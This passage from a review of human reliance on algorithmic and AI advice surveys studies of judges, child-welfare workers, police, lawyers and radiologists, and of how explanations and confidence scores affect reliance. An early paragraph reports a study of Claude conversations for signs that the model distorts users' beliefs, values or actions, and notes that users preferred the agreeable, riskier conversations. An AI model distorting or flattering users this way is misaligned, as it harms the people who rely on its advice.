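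These norms only partly cover the problem in the experiments. A person can endorse her use of a chatbot on reflection and still accept its wrong answers because she overestimates its accuracy. Emotional reliance also differs from letting advice determine a decision. Neither document sets a measurable limit, such as a maximum share of wrong answers that users should accept.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. They found a severe risk in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the rate was higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Users rated the riskier conversations more favourably, which fits the finding that people like agreeable models.

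These data don't directly test whether users rely on Claude in ways they would endorse. A conversation log seldom shows what a person would have decided alone, whether the advice was right, or what they did afterwards. A developer could test this more directly by asking a sample of users for their own answers before the model responds, then following up with them once the right answers are known.

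## Evidence from courts, public agencies and hospitals

In courts and hospitals, unlike in experiments with seeded errors, the right answer often never comes to light.

If a judge rejects a recommendation to release a defendant and jails him until his trial, nobody learns whether he would have turned up for court. Researchers can see only how released defendants behave, so they can tell when a judge was too lenient but not when she was too harsh. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

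Even a complete record of outcomes might not show who was right. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if the judge releases him, not what difference bail would make. Bail might stop one high-risk defendant from offending, while another with the same score would offend either way.

It is also hard to tell why people followed the advice. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could already see each defendant's predicted risk. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, while the predictions stayed the same. Decisions without money bail then became about 50% more common in those cases, relative to high-risk cases. Part of the rise came because the policy also required judges to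 consider the predictions, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimates that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation is blamed less if the defendant reoffends. The results fit this, but judges may also have read the recommendation as a sign of what the court system wanted.

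### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep more low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just below the cut-off, for whom judges received a recommendation against jail, with those just above it. The two groups should otherwise be nearly alike, so a gap between their sentences shows the recommendation's effect. Offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations against jail.

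Stevenson and Doleac also compared offenders who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after the change. Overall, nonviolent offenders were as likely to go to jail or prison as before, because harsher treatment of high scorers offset the leniency towards low scorers. They found no robust evidence that fewer people reoffended. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

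This is partly because judges had other aims. Young people reoffend more, so they got high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Introducing the score raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the rise was 15 points. The version later published under the same title (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) concludes that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

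A judge who keeps a 19-year-old with a high risk score out of prison may agree that he is likely to reoffend but still think prison is wrong for him. Her decision departs from the advice, but it isn't a mistaken prediction. Judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores, which is harder to defend and resembles selective adherence.

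The scores also provided limited information. Even Stevenson and Doleac's own model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. It could still sort many defendants by risk, but it is unclear how much of that information judges already had.

### Two randomised trials of a bail score

Bail provides a simpler test, because judges are mainly supposed to consider whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reported the first results of a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for a defendant's age and criminal history. Local rules then turn its scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The judge saw the assessment, which contained no planted errors, only if the case number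 ended in an even digit, and she was free to ignore it.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how such a trial deals with the missing outcomes. The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 defendants in each group.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, no misconduct | 500 | 520 |
| Released without bail, misconduct | 200 | 180 |
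| Cash bail | 300 | 300 |

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so each should contain the same number of people who would behave well without bail. If the judge released 20 more of them when she saw the score, she must have set unnecessary bail for 20 fewer. She also released 20 fewer people who went on to misbehave, so she made 40 fewer errors. The comparison works even though nobody can tell how many of the 300 bail orders were unnecessary. It assumes that defendants don't know whether the judge saw the score, since that knowledge might change their behaviour.

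In the real trial, which covered 1,891 cases, the judge released 75% of defendants without cash bail when the score was hidden and 74% when she saw it. In the preliminary data, 28% of defendants whose scores were hidden went on to new criminal activity, compared with 27% of those whose scores she saw. There were hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, found no significant change in the accuracy of the judge's decisions when she saw the score.

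The Utah trial in *Triage Score* used the same assessment in 9,855 cases. Judges decided from written files, without a hearing. The researchers obtained those files, including the arresting officer's statement, so they could adjust for everything the judge had seen. The table shows how often judges in each trial decided differently from the recommendation, calculated from the published figures.

| Place and recommendation | Differed when hidden | Differed when shown |
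|---|---|---|
| Dane County, release without cash bail | 15% | 11% |
| Dane County, cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Utah, release without cash bail | 80% | 72% |
| Utah, stricter than release | 15% | 16% |

Only the difference between the columns can be an effect of the advice. In Dane County, seeing the recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points across all cases. In Utah, judges went against release recommendations about 8 percentage points less often when they saw them, but they still went against most of them.

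The judges also departed from the recommendations in opposite directions. The Dane County judge was usually more lenient, while the Utah judges were much harsher. Saying only that judges "ignore algorithms" would leave out this difference, which matters a great deal to defendants.

### What departures from the score cost

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if Dane County had followed every recommendation. The trial can't show this exactly, because some people the judge put on bail would have gone free under the recommendations, and nobody knows how they would have behaved without bail. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst possible results. Even in the best case, the recommendations would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did.

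Whether that makes the judge better depends on how bad unnecessary bail is. For new violent offences, the data favour her if one unnecessary bail order is at least 0.35 times as bad as one release that leads to such an offence. For missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63. Below these thresholds, the data favour neither the judge nor the assessment. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024 that received the same facts as the assessment, was also harsher than the judge.

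Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, were much more critical of judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Cases there are assigned to judges almost at random. The most lenient judges release many defendants whom stricter judges would detain, so their cases help show how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released. The researchers used this to estimate how each judge would have done by following the algorithm while releasing the same share of defendants.

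On average, the judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10% did better, and in a survey they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, which the algorithm did not consider. The weaker judges gave more weight to race. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing about a violent offence by someone else on pretrial release.

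The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Dane County, about 36% of recommendations were for cash bail, but the judge imposed it in only 25% of cases when she had not seen the recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge and the recommendations at those different rates, so a strict cut-off made the recommendations look worse. Angelova and colleagues kept the release rate the same, so they compared only how well judges and the algorithm identified risky defendants. A score can rank defendants well and still lead to too much cash bail if the cut-off is too strict. In that case, changing the cut-off would help more than persuading judges to follow the recommendations.

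### A faulty score in child welfare

Field studies seldom reveal how professionals respond to advice that researchers know to be wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) is an exception. It examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score based on a family's records to help decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. After the county introduced the tool, a technical fault fed it some wrong inputs, and workers saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later calculated what the scores should have been.

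Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova report that workers' decisions moved closer to the algorithm's assessments after the tool was introduced, so the workers did not simply ignore it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the fault had distorted the score, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

The workers could not see the corrected scores, but they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records. They may have rejected a wrong score because the other evidence contradicted it, without suspecting a fault, and that would still be appropriate reliance. However, the study checked the displayed scores against the corrected ones, not against what was happening to the child, and a corrected score can also be a poor prediction.

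Departing from an algorithm's advice can also make child welfare decisions fairer. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a study in which Pennsylvania call screeners made the racial gap in investigations smaller than it would have been under the algorithm alone. They did so by assessing each case as a whole and allowing for the algorithm's limitations.

### Wrongful arrests and invented court cases

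Police use facial recognition software to compare an image from a crime scene with a database of photographs. The software returns possible matches, and officers decide whether to arrest anyone. In January 2020, after a false match, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed. By January 2025, *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed such matches. Basic checks, such as asking about an alibi, could have cleared most of these people. Other cases have been reported since. In one, New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, although he was about eight inches taller than the suspect.

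After facial recognition software finds a match, police sometimes show the matched person's photograph to a witness. The software picks out people who resemble the suspect, and the same resemblance can mislead the witness. Treating the witness's agreement as independent confirmation of the match is a form of correlation neglect.

Lawyers have made a similar mistake with language models. In 2023, two lawyers in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* admitted filing a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. They could have found the error by looking the decisions up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases worldwide that involve material invented by AI. By November 2025 the database contained more than 500 cases, some of them from people without a lawyer, and new ones were appearing daily.

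These lists prove that such errors happen, even among professionals who could have checked. They do not show how often, because nobody has a reliable count of all the court filings prepared with AI, or of all the arrests that followed a facial recognition match. For example, 500 bad filings would be 1% of 50,000 but 0.005% of 10 million.

Lists of wrongful arrests and of court filings that cite invented cases miss many errors. An innocent person who accepts a plea bargain may not appear in any count of wrongful arrests. An invented case is easy to expose because the other side can look it up, but a misleading summary of a real case is harder to spot. The lists also leave out lawyers who find an invented case in a draft and delete it. A growing list may reflect wider use of AI or closer scrutiny as well as more careless checking.

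### Two ways of using software in breast screening

Breast screening shows that results can depend heavily on when the advice is given. In the United States, computer-aided detection came into use in the late 1990s. A radiologist first read the mammogram alone, then looked again at places the software had marked.

Computer-aided detection software had shown promise in experiments, but not in two large studies of ordinary practice. Fenton and colleagues (2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres, seven of which adopted the software during the study. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Biopsies rose by about 20%, with no clear gain in cancers found.

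Lehman and colleagues (2015) examined 625,625 later, digital mammograms. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations with or without the software. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways caught 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without it. Neither study assigned the software at random, so differences between centres or patients may explain some of the results.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, newer software also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Standard Swedish screening uses two for every examination. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the scores and, in the riskier examinations, marks on suspicious areas.

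The larger number of cancers found in the AI group left open whether the radiologists were missing others because the software had reassured them. The trial's latest results address this by counting interval cancers, which come to light between one screening and the next. Sánchez reports these figures:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
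| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Large-scale false reassurance is therefore unlikely, although the trial can't rule out a modest rise in interval cancers.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. By these estimates, most of the extra cancers would not have appeared in that time. Finding them early may have helped some women, while others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or such unnecessary diagnoses.

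The difference in workflow could explain much of the contrast with the older American studies. With the older software, a mark could help only if it changed the mind of the radiologist who had just read the image. If the software put two false marks on each examination and five women in 1,000 had cancer, a radiologist would see 400 false marks for every woman with cancer. She would have good reason to dismiss most marks, much as doctors dismiss drug alerts. In MASAI, examinations with high scores also went to a second radiologist, who could find a cancer that the first had missed. This second reading could help even if neither radiologist changed how she responded to advice.

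The newer software was also more accurate, so workflow can't be the whole explanation. The comparison groups differed too, because MASAI compared AI support with two radiologists, while American centres typically used one. To isolate the effect of workflow, researchers would have to use the same software in both workflows and randomly assign women to each.

Software that marks possible problems on medical images can help a single doctor when she can check the marks quickly. Sánchez describes a randomised colonoscopy trial of 685 patients in which software marked possible growths on the live video. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. A doctor can inspect a marked spot at once and remove a growth for testing. But much of the gain was in small adenomas, and the trial did not measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

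### A second reader for collapsed lungs

Software might also serve as a second reader in emergency departments, where a doctor often must read an X-ray before a radiologist does. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) tested this in an online simulation with 231 doctors in Turkey. The doctors were shown 20 chest X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax, or air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. They judged each X-ray without the software, then saw the output of hChestXR, a program already used at the researchers' hospital, and said whether they would order a CT scan.

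The researchers left out every X-ray on which the program had been wrong, so the study can't show how doctors respond to its errors. On the five X-rays with a subtle pneumothorax, doctors initially answered "no" 339 times. They chose a CT scan in 211 of these cases (62%) after seeing the program's mark. The other 128 weren't necessarily all rejections of correct advice, since some doctors may have accepted the diagnosis but seen no need for a scan.

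Cırıl and colleagues report that the share of subtle cases "captured" rose from 54.8% to 85.0%. They counted a case as captured if the doctor recognised it at first or ordered a scan afterwards, so the figure could not have fallen. As in the otitis experiment, there was no control group of doctors who looked at the cases twice without advice.

The rise in CT orders, from 8.1% to 26.7%, is also doubtful. The first question gave the option of ordering a scan only to doctors who were unsure, while the second gave it to all doctors. The two answers contradicted each other in 30% of cases. Without those cases, orders rose from 11.5% to 16.7%, with no significant increase for patients who had no pneumothorax. The program may well help doctors find cases they would otherwise miss, but its effect in a working emergency department is unknown.

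### Field effects beside laboratory effects

Most of these effects look much smaller than those found in the laboratory. Seeing a recommendation moved the Dane County judge's decisions towards it by about 6 percentage points. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 60 percentage points lower when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right.

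Most field studies, however, average over all cases, including those where the advice was right. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points but only 2% of advice is wrong, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points, which a trial the size of Dane County's could not detect.

Computer-aided mammography allows a rough comparison on the same scale. In the British eye-tracking experiment, readers' detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 32 percentage points lower when they saw its prompts. If the older American software missed one cancer in five and had the same effect, radiologists' overall detection rate would be 6.4 points lower. For the 107 radiologists in the American study, it was 6.3 points lower. The close match is partly luck, since the one in five is an assumption and the calculation ignores any cancers the software helped radiologists find. But the calculation shows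 that a large effect in the laboratory can be consistent with a modest one in the field.

Laboratory and court findings differ more clearly in direction. Laboratory participants often follow wrong advice, while judges in Virginia and Utah rejected most recommendations for leniency. These judges had their own aims and information, and could reject a recommendation with little consequence for themselves. Many laboratory participants were novices with little else to rely on. Kentucky's judges, however, changed their decisions substantially when a recommendation may have made leniency safer for them.

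The fault that produced wrong child-welfare scores is the closest field equivalent to an error planted in an experiment, and workers did not follow some of those scores. But this was a single fault in one office, where workers routinely had other evidence about each family.

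## Explanations and displayed confidence

The child-welfare workers who rejected faulty scores could compare them with other evidence. Many designers hope to supply such evidence by having the system explain each recommendation. If lung-cancer software highlights a mark outside the lung, for example, a radiologist has good reason to doubt its diagnosis.

An explanation can expose bad advice only if it contains some sign of the error, and the decision-maker makes the effort to look for that sign and can recognise it. Experiments suggest that at least one of these conditions often fails.

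### When the explanation hides the error

Many explanations of an AI model's output come from a second program that approximates the model. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case and estimates how much each feature, such as a word or a region of an image, contributed to the result. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, warns that these approximations may misrepresent how the original model works.

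She describes a project that used three neural networks to classify brain scans by stage of dementia. Each network was right on more than 82% of the test scans, but LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each one. The networks may have used different regions, so this doesn't prove that LIME was wrong. But a doctor who saw one highlighted scan couldn't tell whether the network had used the highlighted regions.

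An accurate explanation can hide an error too. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of software that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. One review opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The software labels it positive and highlights the praise. Those words are positive and did influence the label, so the explanation looks sound although the label is wrong. Correct advice can also come with a bad explanation, and someone who rejects the advice for that reason makes a mistake she might otherwise have avoided.

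Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation should above all help the person verify the answer, and that describing the system's workings matters less. Suppose a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer without knowing how the system found it.

### Recognising a bad explanation

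In a 2023 study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians resist a faulty model's advice. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They saw two cases without advice and six with an AI model's predictions, which the researchers had systematically biased in three cases. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

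Without advice, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how far the advice moved it, in percentage points.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations reduced the harm from biased predictions by about 2 points, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so explanations may have prevented more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse.

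In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the difficulty is that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. A highlighted patch on an X-ray marks an area that affected the prediction, but the clinician still has to work out what the model detected there and whether it matters.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The surgeons worked through the three conditions in sequence, so even that small gain may have come from practice.

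Some studies report that explanations improve accuracy. One is *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, but it used only cases where the advice was correct, so anything that made participants agree with the advice more often would have looked like an improvement.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

A system that is much more accurate than its users creates a similar problem, because users will score higher just by following it more often. Bansal and colleagues avoided this by matching the AI's accuracy to people's on three tasks. One used the law-school questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. In the other two, participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative.

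Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed each version of each task. The advice came from classifiers built on RoBERTa, a language model far older than today's chatbots. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law-school questions. The classifiers produced the errors themselves, though the researchers selected the reviews to set the error rate.

One group saw each recommendation with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or short written arguments for the law-school questions. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the recommendation and score, and 88% when the software also highlighted words that supported its recommendation. In no task did explanations, even those produced by a human expert, make people significantly more accurate than the recommendation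 and score alone.

The overall averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the recommendation was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

On the book reviews, however, people did about 5% better with highlights than without them when the advice was wrong. Most of the classifier's errors were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned the right answer after each review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the classifier less after seeing these obvious mistakes, so explanations may increase over-reliance mainly when people can't easily spot the errors themselves.

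Participants also described how they had used the advice. Of roughly 330 sampled descriptions from people who had seen explanations, 29 mentioned using the explanations to read faster and 17 mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. People may have done either without mentioning it. Still, some participants seem to have read the highlights instead of the rest of the review, which they needed to catch an error.

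### Making the check cheaper

Perhaps people neglect explanations because checking them takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that reading an argument for an answer to a law-school question takes about as much effort as answering it. If an explanation doesn't make checking easier, people have no more reason to check than before.

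They tested this in five experiments with a total of 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong on one maze in five. Some participants also saw the suggested route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the drawn route reduced over-reliance when the mazes were large (50 by 50 squares), but made no clear difference when they were small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25). Following a drawn line through a large maze takes much less effort than solving the maze alone.

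The remaining experiments varied the effort and the reward:

- When the route appeared as written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions more often than when they saw it drawn. The written version was no better than having no explanation.
- When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each, so the true rate could still be a few per cent.
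- When a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, over-reliance fell. This experiment had 114 participants.
- In the last experiment, with 76 people, participants placed a higher value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

This is good evidence that people will use an explanation when checking it is easy or when more is at stake. But every wrong suggestion came with a route that anyone could see crossed a wall. The clinicians in Jabbour's study, by contrast, could examine a highlighted X-ray carefully and still not know whether the prediction was right.

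Fok and Weld argue more broadly that explanations lead to complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, only to the extent that people can use the explanations to verify the advice. They listed 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of these, and all five showed complementarity. In the other 24, they found no clear case where explanations had produced it. Three of the 24 did show complementarity, but so did the same tasks when people saw only recommendations and confidence scores.

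The split looks less impressive because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they could see the results when they did so. One of the five successes, a quiz experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, is also in doubt. Bansal and colleagues, a team that included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed what appears to be the same experiment among those without complementarity, and noted that the AI's exact accuracy had not been reported.

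The logic of the argument is sound, though, and a worked example from Fok and Weld shows how much verification could achieve. Suppose an AI identifies only 10% of images correctly, but its explanations let anyone see at once whether it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone can accept the correct 10% and solve the rest herself, which gives

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

If people can check the answers, advice that is wrong nine times in ten still raises accuracy from 80% to 82% for one person and from 50% to 55% for another. If neither could check the answers, the advice would be almost worthless to them.

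Many tasks don't allow such a check. A drawn route shows that an exit is reachable, but not that it is the nearest of three. Fok and Weld suggest that the AI would have to draw the shortest route to each exit to show that. No explanation can verify a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. At best, the explanation can reveal a bad reason for the prediction.

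In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often don't improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.

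Computer scientists publish much of their work in conference papers, including the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Romeo and Conti excluded such papers, so their conclusion draws on largely separate evidence. But their search required terms such as "automation bias" or "over-reliance", which may have favoured studies designed to find those problems.

### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is easier to read than an explanation. It estimates how likely the advice is to be right, and it is calibrated if the advice is right as often as estimated. Advice marked 80% should be right eight times in ten. If it is right only six times in ten, the system is overconfident.

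Neural networks often produce poorly calibrated confidence scores, as did the classifiers that Bansal and colleagues used for the reviews. The researchers compared the scores with the classifiers' actual accuracy on a separate set of reviews and adjusted the scores to match.

Even calibrated confidence scores may not help anyone find the errors. Each of the two imaginary systems below is calibrated and is right in 80 of 100 cases.

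| System | Cases | Score shown | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 96% | 48 | 2 |
| B | 50 | 64% | 32 | 18 |

Users can learn from system A's scores how often it errs, but not which cases to check. A person who checks only the low-scoring half of system B's cases will look at 18 of its 20 errors. B's scores have what Lee and See call resolution. But the other two errors have scores of 96%, and someone who relies on the scores will probably miss them.

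The way a well-calibrated score is displayed can also make it misleading. For the law-school questions, which had four options, Bansal and colleagues showed scores for only the two most likely options and scaled them to add up to 100%. If a calibrated model gave the four options 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, participants would see 60% and 40%. The recommended answer would seem more likely to be right than wrong, although it had only a 45% chance of being right.

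### Less agreement without better answers

Bansal and colleagues had no group that saw recommendations without confidence scores, so their experiments can't isolate the effect of the scores. They also tested explanations that changed with the score. When the classifier was more than about 89% confident in its verdict on a review, the software highlighted evidence only for the recommended answer. At lower confidence, it also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer.

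Participants agreed with low-scoring advice less often than did people who always saw highlights for only the recommended answer. Their final answers were not significantly more accurate, although agreeing less with low-scoring advice looks like better reliance because that advice was wrong more often.

In each set of 50 reviews, 25 fell below the confidence threshold, and the classifier was right on 18 of those and wrong on seven. If a participant rejected ten of the 25 recommendations at random, she would on average avoid 2.8 errors and reject 7.2 right answers. Because each review had only two possible answers, she gains from her rejections only if more than half of the advice she rejects is wrong. On the law-school questions, which had more than two possible answers, she could reject a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. She can use a low score to decide where to be careful,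 but she still needs the skill to judge the review herself.

Some participants used the AI's confidence scores as a simple cut-off. Of 409 descriptions that Bansal and colleagues analysed, 90 mentioned the scores, and 24 of those mentioned a threshold below which the person was less likely to accept the advice. Most thresholds were between 80% and 100%, though one was as low as 65%.

A fixed threshold for accepting the system's advice doesn't account for how likely the person is to be right. Suppose she is 60% sure of one answer and the system gives the other a 75% probability. If both figures are calibrated, she should usually switch, but with a threshold of 85% she would keep her own answer. People can also make the reverse error and follow advice when their own answer is more likely to be right. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues saw the AI's probabilities, and its uncertain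 predictions still made their diagnoses worse.

Researchers usually judge each decision by its outcome, so good use of a calibrated confidence score can count as over-reliance. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person followed whichever was more likely to be right, their own judgment or the AI's. By that standard, someone who is right 60% of the time and follows advice with a confidence score of 80% is relying on it appropriately, even though two in ten of those decisions will be wrong.

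### Explanations and sources from language models

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers unasked. These reasons support the answer but don't necessarily describe how the model arrived at it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studies how such explanations affect reliance.

The researchers began by watching 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT-4o in June 2024. They planted no errors. In 13 of 48 tasks, the chatbot's first answer was wrong, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those. When participants repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation, they gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases.

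Links to sources seemed more useful. In one task, a puzzle about doubling grains of rice, ChatGPT used the wrong size for a Go board. The participant accepted the answer at first but found the mistake after checking sources. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer despite wrong advice 11 times, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. These numbers are too small to establish an effect, so Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment.

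In one study, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no factual questions after being shown AI responses that the researchers had made in advance with ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity. Half of the responses were wrong. The researchers varied whether each response included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Sources made people less likely to follow wrong answers and more likely to follow right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was none.

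One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The explanation for the correct answer was that Brazil has 213 million of the continent's 440 million people, or about 48%. Readers can check the division, but if either population figure were wrong, the explanation would look just as convincing. With a link to population statistics, they can check the figures too. A contradiction is even easier to use, because readers can see that something is wrong without outside evidence.

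The result for contradictions is less certain than the result for sources. The researchers used contradictions that had arisen naturally, in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, rather than adding them at random. Those three questions may therefore have differed from the others in other ways.

Kim and colleagues recorded no unaided answers, and they chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. This inflates the level of over-reliance, but comparisons between the randomly assigned types of response remain valid.

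Sources help only if they are relevant and people read them. In the study with 16 people, participants checked sources in 30 tasks and still agreed with a wrong answer in four of them. In the larger experiment, sources also made people more confident in their answers, so a link that doesn't support the claim could give false reassurance.

### Doubt in words

A language model can also express uncertainty in words, such as "I'm not sure, but". Blanchard and colleagues list an earlier experiment by Kim's team in which an AI search tool answered medical questions. Some of its wrong answers expressed doubt in the first person and others impersonally. Summarizing this and similar research, Kim and colleagues write that only some ways of communicating uncertainty help people rely on language models appropriately.

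Like a low confidence score, a phrase such as "I'm not sure" helps readers choose what to check only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. If a model adds the phrase equally often to both, readers may become more cautious about all its answers, which reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

A language model's internal probabilities may distinguish its stronger answers from its weaker ones even when its prose sounds equally certain about both. Readers see only the prose. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied the resulting gap between how accurate language models are and how accurate readers think they are. Blanchard and colleagues report that matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence can narrow this gap. Readers with a better idea of when the model is likely to be wrong still need a way to find the right answer.

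## Timing, friction, warnings and training

Designers can also leave the advice unchanged but delay it, hide it until someone asks for it, warn people about its errors, or let them practise on cases where it is wrong. Most of these measures are based on the assumption that people could catch many errors but don't try, because accepting the advice is easier.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes the decision-maker think before she accepts advice. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor who is about to settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. With automated advice, it usually takes one of these forms:

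- She gives her own answer before the advice appears, and can then change it.
- She sees the case at once but has to wait for the advice.
- The advice stays hidden until she asks for it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested all three cognitive forcing designs in *To trust or to think* (2021). They had 199 people make choices about nutrition with suggestions from a simulated AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Comparison groups either used one of two ordinary displays, which showed everything immediately, or worked without AI. People followed wrong suggestions significantly less often with the cognitive forcing designs than with the ordinary displays.

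Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A hospital that lets staff choose their favourite interface may therefore end up with the one that protects patients least. The gains were larger among people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. People who would rather not think hard can wait out a delay without considering the problem, or type in a quick guess to make the advice appear.

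Buçinca and colleagues reported the results of their three designs together. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* that this makes it hard to tell whether advice on request would have worked by itself.

### Fewer errors of one kind, more of the other

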